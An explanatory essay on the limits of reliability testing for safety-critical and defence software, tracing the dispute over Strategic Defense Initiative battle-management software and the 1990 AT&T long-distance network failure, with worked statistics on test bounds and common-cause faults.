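# Can complex defence and autonomous software be tested for reliability under realistic conditions?

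## What a test can and cannot show about reliability

Reliability testing means running a system and counting its failures to judge how well it will work later. The makers of most products can test for a while, start selling, and fix the faults that customers report. But an interceptor missile, a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system or an airliner's flight control system has to work the first time it is needed, sometimes in conditions that nobody can stage beforehand. Engineers have long disputed how much a test can establish about such systems. The dispute reached the newspapers in 1985, when the computer scientist David Parnas argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody would ever have grounds to trust the software of a proposed shield against nuclear missiles. It has since come up again over self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and the most capable AI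 models.

### Faults, failures and the conditions of use

A failure is wrong behaviour, such as an interceptor missing its target or a program printing the wrong sum. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, also count a correct answer that misses a deadline set in the requirements. A fault is the mistake in the design or code that causes a failure when conditions trigger it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call a fault dormant until it is triggered, which can take a very long time. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reproduces figures on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

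Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. A system with many faults that rarely cause failures can therefore be more reliable than one with a single fault that causes a failure every day. For equipment that is on standby most of the time, such as a reactor's shutdown system, engineers prefer to state the probability of failure each time it is needed.

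The words "under stated conditions" matter because a system's reliability can change with its operational profile, even if the code stays the same. The operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions the system meets in real use, and how often each occurs. A cash machine's profile would include many withdrawals, some mistyped codes, and an occasional power cut during a payment.

### Why software differs from a bridge

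A bridge that carries a forty-tonne lorry will carry a thirty-nine-tonne one, and an engineer who has measured how far the deck bends under both can make a good guess about forty-one tonnes. Parnas explains why in the first of his essays. Continuous functions describe the behaviour of a bridge or an analogue circuit, so within the normal operating range a small change in input makes a small change in output, and there are "no hidden surprises". The engineer can do the mathematics, test that the parts stay within their range, and then rely on the system's behaviour throughout that range.

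Software is discrete, meaning that it moves between separate states, and Musa and Ackerman observe that one wrong bit among thousands of input bits can make a run fail. Parnas notes that discrete machines built before digital computers had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have vastly more states, but they consist largely of many copies of small circuits, and an engineer can test one such circuit exhaustively. Programs also have a huge number of states but lack this repetition, so engineers can't test them exhaustively in the same way.

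Testing every possible input can be impractical even for simple multiplication. A computer at the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's university contained a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* put the time for trying them all at more than 10,000 years. Faster hardware does not solve the problem, because present-day processors multiply 64-bit numbers. At a billion multiplications a second, trying every 27-bit pair would take about seven months, but trying every 64-bit pair would take some 10^22 years.

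Dijkstra concluded from this that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Taken literally, this often-quoted remark is too strong. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that if a function has only a few possible inputs, trying every one of them does prove it correct. Dijkstra confined his argument to a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box. Someone who can read the code may see that a whole range of inputs takes the same path through it, and reason from one to the rest. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, states that a successful test on one input is no evidence about a similar one, but this too holds only if the tester treats the software as a black box. Programmers who can see the code know that mistakes gather at the edges of ranges, and they aim their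 tests there.

### Is software easier to test than anything else?

Mark Halpern, who had been programming for close to fifty years, took the opposite view from the critics in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense* (2005). He called software the most docile tool that anyone has developed. It never wears out, testing does not damage it, and it always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. A rocket motor burns once, while a program can run a million times overnight and go into service unchanged the next day. Halpern blamed bugs on people, who pile up code until it overwhelms them and then decline to pay for cleaning it up. Microsoft Word cost about $200, and he guessed that a thoroughly debugged version would have cost closer to $2,000, which he would not have paid. He thought a government protecting itself against nuclear attack would pay for that level of debugging,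 and could have software that was virtually free of bugs.

Halpern is right that a program responds the same way to the same inputs, and programmers rely on this when they rerun old tests to check that a change has broken nothing. But he defines dependability as this consistency, so a program that crashes every 29 February would count as dependable. Littlewood accepts that a fault will cause a failure whenever exactly the same circumstances recur, but nobody knows when that will next happen in real use. This uncertainty about the world outside the program makes even a deterministic program's reliability a matter of probability.

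A large budget may well buy excellent software, but its reliability still has to be demonstrated. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability engineers achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before the system goes into service, and whoever has to decide whether to rely on the system can judge only by what has been demonstrated.

### How much a clean record proves

If testers cannot try everything, they can sample. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, and that the outcome of one trial has no influence on the next. A single trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A bad system may have a lucky run, but the worse it is, the less likely the luck. The useful value of p is the one at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

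(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the probability of failure is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Doctors use the same reasoning when no patient in a small trial has had a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact 95% limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

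If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 3/n rule supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. A system that failed exactly that often would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time, and a worse system would do so even less often. It would get through 1,000 trials about 37% of the time, so 1,000 clean trials are too few to support the same claim. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system meets the claim, which also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand.

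*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that gives the same figure of 3,000. For 99% confidence the number rises to about 4,600, and at any given confidence level, showing that the probability of failure is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Reliability is no easier to show for equipment that runs continuously. Littlewood cites a simple argument that a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another thousand.

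### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The trials have to match the operational profile, so that each situation comes up about as often as it would in real use. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a shutdown system with about 100,000 lines of code. Its builders tested the code intensively, but Littlewood reports that the tests were not statistically representative of real operation, so nobody could calculate a failure probability directly from the results. Experts had to weigh them with other evidence, and agreed that together they supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. The original requirement had been one in 10,000, but a reassessment of the whole plant's safety found the weaker figure sufficient. Engineers ran statistical tests on the software after licensing.

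Armed forces try to meet this condition with operational tests, in which typical users operate the system under conditions meant to resemble real use. A developer's own test only checks whether a design works. Where no test range can supply the conditions, testers can sometimes use an accredited simulation, which officials have accepted for a stated use after comparing it with real measurements. It can produce thousands of trials at little cost, but the bound then depends on how well the simulation matches reality in situations nobody has measured.

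Testers also have to notice each failure, which is difficult because they usually compare what a program does with its requirements, and the requirements can be wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. According to Daniels and Tudor, one contributing cause was a requirement that delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers by letting them deploy only when both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. The software met its requirements, so a tester checking it against them would have marked that landing as a success.

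Test results apply only while the software stays unchanged. Even Halpern concedes that a revised program is back in its pre-release condition, "with all the shakiness that implies". A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, so for safety-critical systems Littlewood's cautious rule is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the trials since the last fix. Jackson's rule is stricter. If testing has found ten bugs, he wants about 20,000 further tests without a failure before anyone claims a failure rate of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence, because finding bugs is evidence that there are more. That is about four times as many tests as Littlewood's rule requires. Both rules contradict the common feeling that a program that has been repaired many times must be nearly free of bugs.

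Daniels and Tudor object to the bound itself because they doubt that p stays the same from one trial to the next, except in very simple programs that keep no memory of earlier runs. Suppose a program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs, and gives a wrong answer when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. After 65,535 correct runs, the formula puts the failure probability below one in 20,000, but the next run is certain to fail. Or suppose a program mishandles leap days and goes into service on 1 March 2016. It will run correctly for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

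Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples do not count against the method because they break its conditions, which require runs to be independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini also defended probabilistic evaluation in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. Ladkin's reply is mathematically sound, but meeting those conditions in practice takes the tester a good deal of work. The tester can handle the counter by restarting the program before each trial or by letting each trial run as long as real service would. The leap day is harder to handle, because a tester can include it only after realising that the date matters.

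### Three objections to testing

Some critics accept the formula but object that nobody can run as many trials as it requires on one unchanged version. Three thousand runs of a shutdown system are feasible. But regulators expect flight controls to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, and no developer leaves a program unchanged for that long. The usual response is to add other kinds of evidence, such as analysis of the code, and to set it all out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended something very close to this, called a "dependability case", because testing alone is usually insufficient.

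The objection that test conditions are unrealistic concerns the operational profile, and more trials do not answer it. Ten thousand clear-weather runs on a test range do not improve the reliability bound for a jammed radar in a storm. With weapons, an enemy also deliberately chooses many of the inputs to cause failures, so there may be no settled profile to sample before the battle.

The third objection concerns interacting parts. A system may be too large or too expensive to test whole, so its builders test the pieces and combine the results. They are then making a claim about a whole system that they have tested only in pieces. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. For 200 components at 99% each, that comes to only 13%, even before counting faults in how the components work together.

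Combining test results can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Two safety channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent. Littlewood cites experiments in which programs written separately for the same task did not fail independently, partly because their designers made similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Common-cause failures, in which one fault or event makes many parts fail together, can raise the chance of both channels failing from one in a million to nearly one in 1,000. Parts also change at different times. Parnas expected the missile shield's sensors and weapons to be modified independently of one another, so even a successful test of the whole system would soon apply only to an earlier version.

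## The missile shield of the 1980s: Parnas's argument and the replies

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to find out whether weapons on the ground and in orbit could shoot down a Soviet missile attack. Newspapers nicknamed it Star Wars. Software would have to coordinate the whole defence, a job the programme called battle management. The argument over whether anyone could trust that software began inside the programme's advisory panel on computing.

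### What the software had to do

The panel's report, *Summer Study 1985* (Eastport Study Group, 1985), describes the stages of a missile's flight. The booster burns for only a few minutes, during which the missile is large, fragile and easy to spot. The missile then releases a carrier that launches about ten warheads on slightly different paths, perhaps with decoys among them. The warheads and decoys coast through space together for 20 to 30 minutes. The atmosphere then separates the light decoys from the heavy warheads, but by that point the defence may have as little as 40 seconds left.

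The planners wanted to attack missiles at every stage of flight. Hitting them while their boosters burned required weapons in orbit, an idea that Golden Dome, the American missile shield announced in 2025, has revived. The panel assumed that an orbiting weapon could reach targets about 2,000 kilometres away. At that range, one weapon would cover about 2.5% of the Earth's surface, so if every Soviet missile were launched from the same place, only about one weapon in forty would be near enough to fire at the boosters.

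The software would have to detect the launches, work out where the missiles were heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets, and check whether each shot had worked. According to *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, even an early version would have to track hundreds of thousands of objects and decide how to attack thousands of them. People would set the level of alert and switch the system on, and computers would do almost everything after that. Estimates of the software's size ranged from two to thirty times that of the largest system at the time. Barry Boehm, who had devised the most popular method of estimating software costs, thought those estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

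### Why Parnas resigned

The programme office asked Parnas and eight other scientists to serve on the panel, at $1,000 a day. Parnas had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and he told the *New York Times* that he had no objection to weapons development in general. But after the panel's first meeting he thought the problem over, and on 28 June 1985 he resigned. He enclosed with his resignation the essays that made the dispute public.

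*Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) also reported the programme's first answer. Commander James Offutt, the official to whom Parnas had addressed his letter, said it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable. He said the purpose of a research programme was to find better ones, and that he was convinced computer simulation would make realistic testing possible.

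### Six reasons for distrust

Parnas listed six characteristics of the system and drew a conclusion from each.

The software would have to recognise targets and decoys that nobody on the American side had seen. Programmers would have to decide how often to sample a sensor, which signals to discard as noise, and what pattern counts as a warhead, all based on assumptions about enemy weapons. The enemy would in effect choose the operational profile, the mix of inputs the software receives in use. If the assumptions were wrong, or if the enemy changed something on the day of battle, Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors".

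The computers would form a network, and nobody could predict which parts would still work once an attacker began jamming links and destroying satellites. Parnas had seen programs keep working after losing some of their parts, but only where engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, failures were rare and independent of one another, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought the missile shield would meet none of these conditions.

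The shield's software would have strict deadlines, because a shot that comes too late is useless. Engineers usually meet such deadlines by working out the heaviest possible load in advance and building a timetable for it into the program. The shield's load would depend on the number and appearance of the targets, and the computing power left to handle it would depend on the attack. Parnas doubted that anyone could predict even the worst case.

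Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first real use. Parnas knew of no large software system that had gone into service without extensive realistic testing. Crews tested even minor changes to a military aircraft's software on the ground and then in flights that came close to battle conditions, and faults still turned up in combat.

Parnas also argued that there would be no time to repair the missile shield's software during a war, which he expected to last between 30 and 90 minutes. He thought software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field, which the military often makes. He described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

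Finally, the battle-management software would have to connect many sensors and weapons. Most of these would have large programs of their own, which different teams would keep changing. In Parnas's experience, software gets harder to build as the number of separately changing parts grows, and harder still when the connections between them also change.

Some of these difficulties depend on the design. The panel proposed reducing the number of connections, adding spare computers, and letting parts of the network act alone when they lose contact with the rest. This was a reasonable answer on the network, the deadlines and the many parts. But under any design, the defenders could not see the enemy's decoys in advance or rehearse a nuclear war, and programmers would not have time to make repairs during one. Parnas's argument was much stronger on these three points.

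### Would it fail, or would nobody know?

Parnas made two claims that are easy to confuse. He predicted that the software would not work, a claim about what Littlewood called achieved reliability. He also argued that nobody would ever have good grounds for believing that it worked, which concerns the reliability that engineers can demonstrate.

Parnas's six points support the claim about trust much better than they support the prediction, and he himself stressed trust. He told Mohr that the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". This was enough for his purposes, because Reagan had wanted to make nuclear missiles obsolete, and a government that cannot rely on its shield will keep its own missiles and go on fearing the other side's.

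John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, disputed the prediction. In a draft statement, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he argued that no law of computer science stops people from making even the most complex program reliable. He wrote that programmers could simulate a battle more demanding than the real one was likely to be, prove parts of the program correct, and have a computer check the proofs. He pointed out that many programs already contained routines for emergencies that were too dangerous or expensive to stage, and that engineers had ways of making these routines reliable. He also cited AT&T's telephone switching software, which had worked when the company turned it on without an end-to-end test.

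McCarthy was right that there is no such law. Parnas was generalising from projects he knew, which cannot rule out an exception. But McCarthy's methods do less to answer the claim about trust. A proof shows that a program does what its specification requires, and the specification would contain the same guesses about Soviet decoys as the program. Parnas had written one of his essays on why he did not expect proofs to solve the problem.

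McCarthy also complained that the critics were judging software whose requirements nobody yet knew. The programme had not chosen its weapons or sensors, so in his view a figure such as ten million instructions, which critics often quoted, was "as good or bad as any other". This is a fair objection to anyone who claimed to know how big the program would be. It is weaker against Parnas, because the enemy's tactics would remain unknown until the battle, even after research had settled which weapons the United States built.

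McCarthy also observed that the Soviet Union would need software for its decoys and other countermeasures, and would find it hard to debug. That is true, but the attacker has an easier job because it can test a new decoy on a single missile, while the defence has to cope with all the missiles and countermeasures at once.

### The panel's answer: parts that work alone

The panel met for 17 days that summer and thanked Parnas by name in its report. It agreed with much of what he said. It wrote that software of this size "will contain errors", expected no breakthrough that would allow anyone to write ten million lines without a fault, and accepted that no law or formula can predict whether a large software project will succeed. It also severely criticised the designs that contractors had submitted. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons and left battle management to be added later,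 at less than 5% of the total cost. The panel judged these designs unlikely to succeed because they required excessively sophisticated software and nobody could test them adequately.

Unlike Parnas, the Eastport Study Group thought a different design would solve the problem. It conceded that a missile defence could never be tested at full scale short of a war, but the same was true of America's own nuclear missiles, and people trusted those. The group gave two reasons for this trust. First, missiles work independently, so if one type hits its target in 16 of 20 test flights, planners can expect about 80% of them to do so in a war. Second, the United States has several kinds of nuclear weapon, on bombers, on submarines and in silos on land, so a Soviet countermeasure against one kind would leave the others effective.

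A missile defence would lose this advantage if its parts depended heavily on one another. The panel gave the example of operating systems, which can seem perfect under a light load and then fail under a heavy one, when delays and faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw. It therefore rejected the idea that the shield had to behave as "a single organism". It preferred a structure like that of an army, whose commander-in-chief does not direct each soldier.

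Small "battle groups" of sensors and weapons would track and shoot at nearby missiles on their own, sending only summaries up the chain of command. This was feasible because radio signals travel much faster than missiles. Sensors a few hundred kilometres apart might exchange measurements every hundredth of a second, but data from the other side of the world could arrive a second or more later. Testers could test each group separately, and if the groups were independent, success with each would be evidence about the whole system. A fault in one group would also not spread to the others.

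Groups that don't communicate may waste shots by firing at the same missile and letting another go. In the panel's preliminary simulations, weapons that chose their own targets during the boost stage needed only about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence to destroy the same number of missiles. That is a modest increase for a system that nobody could otherwise test.

The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, however, that the panel never released the analysis behind this figure, which makes it hard to check. A simple example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose there are 100 missiles, every shot destroys its target, and the weapons pick targets at random without coordinating. With 38 shots they destroy about 32 missiles, which is about 20% more shots than a coordinated defence would need. With 100 shots they destroy about 63, which is 58% more. Real weapons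 would do better by choosing nearby targets and watching for hits, but the percentage of extra shots needed without coordination would still rise as the defence tried to stop more of the attack.

The 20% also applied only to the boost stage. The panel wanted the groups to coordinate while the warheads coasted through space, so that too many would not get through to the same area and overwhelm its last line of defence. It thought this would substantially reduce the number of warheads that got through, but admitted that the coordination would be hard to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation. So even the panel's preferred design still had the problem Parnas described in one important function.

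Two of the panel's members, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, defended its approach against Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. When Cohen cited the space shuttle as an example of large and complex software that worked, Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch up to the last second, but the president cannot ask Moscow to postpone a nuclear war. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, turned the debate into a course for students and compared SDI with five other uses of computers, from chess to fighter jets. He found that only SDI had all the difficulties on his list, which included an intelligent adversary and starting conditions that the adversary controls.

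In Bowyer's view, Parnas had said "We can't test it" and Seitz had replied "We can build it", which did not answer the objection. That may be fair to Seitz's talk, but not to the panel's report, which does address testing. It proposes building the system from independent parts and testing the parts. Whether that would work depends on whether the parts would fail independently.

### A hundred interceptors

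Suppose that a defence has 100 interceptors, each fired at a different warhead, and that each has an 80% chance of hitting. If they succeed or fail independently, the average number of hits is

100 × 0.8 = 80

and the standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays from the average, is

√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4

If each of 100 interceptors has an independent 80% chance of hitting its warhead, the defence would hit between 72 and 88 warheads in more than 95% of attacks. The chance that all 100 would miss is about one in 10^70. The panel reasoned this way about nuclear missiles, and on these assumptions it is right. Testers can fire interceptors one at a time, find that 80% of them hit, and closely predict the result of the battle.

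Now suppose that all 100 interceptors run the same software, and that there is a 10% chance that it contains a fault which disables every one of them in a mass attack, such as a table of targets that overflows when it receives too many entries. The average number of warheads hit falls only from 80 to 72, but the standard deviation rises from 4 to about 24. Even the larger standard deviation understates the change, because the results no longer cluster around the average and the defence hits about 80 warheads nine times out of ten and none the rest of the time.

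Tests of single interceptors would still give a figure of 80%, because one interceptor and one target never fill the table. Ten thousand such tests would make that figure more precise but provide no information about the shared fault. Building more interceptors would not help either, since the fault would disable all of them, however many there were. Nobody could hold even one full-scale mock war, and by the 3/n rule it would take about 30 without a collapse to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of such a fault is below 10%.

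The panel addressed this too by proposing that different companies build different groups, with different hardware and software, so that the groups would be unlikely to share the same faults. Suppose that five groups of 20 interceptors each have their own software, and that each program has a 10% chance of a disabling fault. The average is still 72 hits, but if the faults are independent, the standard deviation falls to about 11 and all five groups would fail together only once in 100,000 attacks.

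But five companies working from the same intelligence report would make the same assumptions about Soviet decoys. If the report was wrong, all five groups might shoot at the decoys, and the chance of total failure would rise back towards one in ten. The panel recognised part of this problem and asked for research on whether programmers working separately tend to make the same mistakes. Experiments later found such shared mistakes, as Littlewood noted.

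Software diversity can also cause failures. The space shuttle carried four computers running identical flight software and a fifth running a different program as a backup. About 20 minutes before an early launch, the backup could not synchronise with the other four, and NASA postponed the flight by a day. The Office of Technology Assessment blamed the attempt to make the system tolerate faults.

### Simulating the war

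Since nobody could stage the battle, the programme planned to simulate it. The Eastport panel thought simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace ordinary testing if it was more thorough than ever before. It recommended that independent groups build several simulators and check them against one another. "Red teams" would invent attacks, and simulated failures in parts of the defence would show how the rest coped. Once the system was in orbit, operators would keep testing it by feeding simulated data to the real sensors and weapons.

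By mid-1987 the programme had committed about $78 million to simulations and the technology for them, more than a quarter of its battle-management money, and about $3 million to making hardware and software tolerate faults.

The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* argued that such tests would be realistic because a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one. This is true of the computer, and it is a real advantage because engineers can run the actual battle program through thousands of simulated wars and find any table that overflows in one of them. But the tests are still limited, because the simulated attacks contain only what their designers thought of.

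The Office of Technology Assessment could not see where the real measurements for checking this simulation would come from. They would have to cover hundreds of missiles rising together, sensors working through the glare of nuclear explosions, and countermeasures that an enemy would have every reason to hide. The office concluded that repeated failure in simulations would be good evidence that the software was undependable, while success would justify some confidence, though nobody could say how much.

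A more general defence of SDI held that engineers never test for the worst case. Henry Spencer (1991), in *Predicting system reliability*, a contribution to an online forum on the risks of computing, pointed out that nobody flies an airliner through the worst possible turbulence before selling it, or waits for the storm of the century before letting people into a building. The space shuttle had an emergency procedure for returning to its launch site that no crew had ever tried. None of the systems built to fight a nuclear war had been through a nuclear attack, yet people credited some of them with keeping the peace for forty years. Spencer suspected that people who demanded a worst-case test often really wanted the project cancelled, and he thought engineers should discuss how to extrapolate from milder tests.

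Spencer is right that everyone depends on extrapolation, but it works less well for software, which does not respond smoothly to increasing loads as wings and buildings do. In one of his own examples, a computer manufacturer ran a huge batch of simulation jobs every night, and the sudden surge of work exposed a fault in an operating system that was already in wide use. The fault could cause a failure only if an interruption fell within a gap of about a hundred billionths of a second, and years of lighter use had not revealed it. A large missile attack would put the same kind of sudden load on defence software.

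### The 1988 study

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment, its advisory body on science, whether the software was feasible. The office's advisory panel included both Parnas and Seitz, as well as Victor Vyssotsky, who had been in charge of the software for Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence. The report appeared in May 1988, and its conclusions were the office's own.

The study found that there might always be unresolvable questions about how dependable the software was and how far to trust any estimate of its dependability. This is Parnas's claim about trust. The office went further and judged that the system had a "significant probability" of failing catastrophically in its first real war. It used "significant" to mean "large enough to take seriously", and counted any loss of 90% or more of the expected performance as catastrophic. A shield designed to stop 10,000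 warheads would therefore have failed catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The office called the 90% figure arbitrary and chose it to illustrate a worst case.

The office also thought that the software might never pass its peacetime tests. Every new Soviet countermeasure would force changes to the software, and in a large system changes eventually introduce more faults than they remove, so the programmers have to start again. The Soviet Union would partly control how soon that happened.

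The study's other main finding on software was that nobody had an adequate model for developing, testing and maintaining a program of this kind. To support this it listed seven features of large systems that people have come to trust:

- long and rough use
- a predictable environment
- failures that cost little
- stable requirements
- well-understood predecessors
- a simple design
- a disciplined development

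SDI lacked the first five, and it was too early to judge the other two. Safeguard at least had stable requirements and a disciplined development, and it was the last in a line of systems going back to the anti-aircraft guns of the Second World War. Its engineers tested it at a range in the Pacific against one or two missiles at a time. It was meant to defend only a small area, and it was never used in battle either.

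The office could not measure the probability of catastrophic failure, and nobody could measure the system's reliability, because there were no data from which to calculate either. Like Parnas, the office based its judgement on comparison with other projects. This was weak support for a numerical estimate, which the office sensibly did not give, but better support for caution, because the shield differed from the successful systems in nearly every respect that the office thought had made them dependable.

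Programme officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They also said that the armed forces had put other systems into service without complete system tests, including the Minuteman nuclear missile and Aegis, which defends Navy ships against air attack.

Minuteman illustrates the panel's reasoning about independence because crews can launch one missile at a time and add up the results. Even so, a missile force needs much less from its software than a shield does. Minuteman missiles fly to fixed targets chosen in advance and do not have to work out what the enemy is doing. A missile force can also tolerate more failures. A large force would still destroy cities if only a tenth of its missiles worked, whereas a shield that stopped only a tenth of 10,000 warheads would let 9,000 through.

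Aegis resembles the shield much more closely, since it has to track many fast objects at once and decide which to shoot at. But the Navy can test a ship against target drones at sea, repair it and test it again, and if the software fails in battle, the Navy may lose a ship rather than the country. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that engineers had built even Aegis under looser constraints than the shield would face, and that its success was "not yet fully determined". The officials' examples show that the Pentagon had never insisted on complete tests, so it would have been inconsistent to reject SDI only because it could not be fully tested, but they do not show that partial tests would have been enough for SDI.

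### How much trust does deterrence need?

McCarthy's draft contains one argument that does not depend on the quality of the software, which is that a shield need not be perfect to deter an attack. If the Soviet Union could not be sure that its missiles would get through, it might not launch them. By 1988 the programme's officials were making much the same case. They said that they had never aimed at a leakproof shield, and they presented the first version as a way to upset Soviet planning. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that version to stop between a few and a modest fraction of the attacking warheads.

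Herbert Lin, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and another critic of the software plans, raised the issue of deterrence directly with the panel. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz (1986) replied that Lin and Parnas were responding to their own concerns and not to the Eastport report, which dealt only with technical and management questions, and that setting national policy was not the panel's job. This was an accurate description of the panel's instructions. But how reliable the software had to be depended on what the government meant to use it for, so the panel could not say that a design was good enough without assuming what that purpose was.

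The Office of Technology Assessment considered whether a shield of uncertain reliability could still deter an attack. Soviet planners would have no better way than the Americans to tell whether the software worked, unless they had a secret countermeasure, such as a fault planted by a saboteur. A shield that had passed every peacetime test might therefore deter them even if it would have collapsed in a war, and if it did deter them, nobody would find out. The office thought the risk of a software failure might seem acceptable for a small first version that added a little doubt to Soviet plans while the United States kept its missiles. But it did not think the United States would want to base a major change in its nuclear strategy, which Reagan had asked for, on a system in which it had little confidence.

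## The telephone network: software made reliable by use

Supporters of the missile shield often cited the American long-distance telephone network as proof that people can trust very large software. Solomon Buchsbaum, a senior executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories and a former chair of the Pentagon's science board, told the Senate that existing ground-based systems had already demonstrated most, if not all, of what battle management needed. In testimony quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, he called the public telephone network the most relevant of these systems.

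*Statement on SDI* (1985), another of McCarthy's drafts, put AT&T's switching program at close to 50 million lines. Ten days earlier, in *Computing for SDI*, he had put it at about ten million instructions, so the exact size is uncertain. Henry Spencer wrote in the online forum *Arms-Discussion Digest V5 #68* (1985) that the worldwide telephone system might be more complex than any battle-management system would ever be, but that the experience would not necessarily carry over to missile defence.

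### What the telephone engineers replied

Some of the people who designed and maintained Bell Laboratories' switching systems wrote to Congress to disagree with Buchsbaum. They reported that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when first added to the network, despite rigorous tests. Newly installed software had about one error per thousand lines, and they wrote that extensive testing and simulation could not find these errors. At that rate, 50 million lines of new code would contain 50,000 errors.

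The network worked anyway because AT&T could find and repair faults while people used it. For about a hundred years, each new switching system had been a small change from the one before. If a new system performed badly, engineers could bring back the old one until they had repaired the new one. They could also route calls around a failed switching centre. AT&T's software may well have worked when the company first turned it on, as McCarthy wrote, but AT&T had an older system to fall back on.

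Callers also tolerated many failures. Barry Shein of Boston University wrote in the same forum that a friend who had developed software at Bell had many stories of its failures. Someone cut off at a pay phone in Manhattan could not know that 25,000 other calls had dropped at the same moment, so he cursed and redialled, and by then a backup was usually running. This account is second-hand, but it helps explain how a network could fail quite often and still have a reputation for never failing.

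The Office of Technology Assessment found that the telephone network had all seven features the office associated with trusted systems. Engineers could measure the traffic and compare it with mathematical models, and they had designed most of the signals the software would receive. Even people who cheated the network generally wanted it to keep working.

### The failure of 15 January 1990

By 1990, AT&T carried its long-distance calls on 114 large switches. The company required its electronic switches to have less than two minutes of downtime a year, according to Iyer, Patel and colleagues (1991), in *Fault-Tolerant Computing*. The switches exchanged messages about calls over a separate signalling network. In each switch, a pair of processors handled these messages and kept a map of which other switches were in service. If one processor failed, the other took over.

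In mid-December 1989 AT&T loaded new software into all 114 switches, partly so that they could reach a backup signalling network faster. The update also changed how a switch returned to service after a short break. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) relays an explanation of the change that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave in a trade magazine. Previously, a returning switch sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. With the new software, it started sending calls without first announcing its return, and the first call to reach each neighbour served as the sign that it was back.

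The fault was in the code that handled that first call. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper (Burke, 1995), outlines the code. The programmer had put a "break" command inside an "if" statement, which was itself inside a block of alternatives. In C, the program's language, "break" exits the whole block. If a second call message arrived while the processor was still dealing with the first, the program skipped the lines that should have processed the new message and went on to later work, which overwrote important data.

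*AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990), an online posting of AT&T's official account, describes what followed. At about 2:30 in the afternoon, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it ran its normal recovery routine, and its neighbours marked it as out of service. When it began sending calls again, each neighbour started to update its map, which left that neighbour's processor vulnerable for several seconds. If two call messages from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged the processor's data and it shut down to restart. The second processor took over, but another closely spaced pair could shut that one down too, cutting the whole switch off from the signalling network.

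When that switch recovered, it also began sending calls, which disrupted its neighbours in the same way. The recovery routine was meant to stop a faulty switch from harming the others, but it spread the failure instead. Every switch had the same fault, so this was a common-cause failure. The second processor in each pair gave little protection because it ran the same program as the first.

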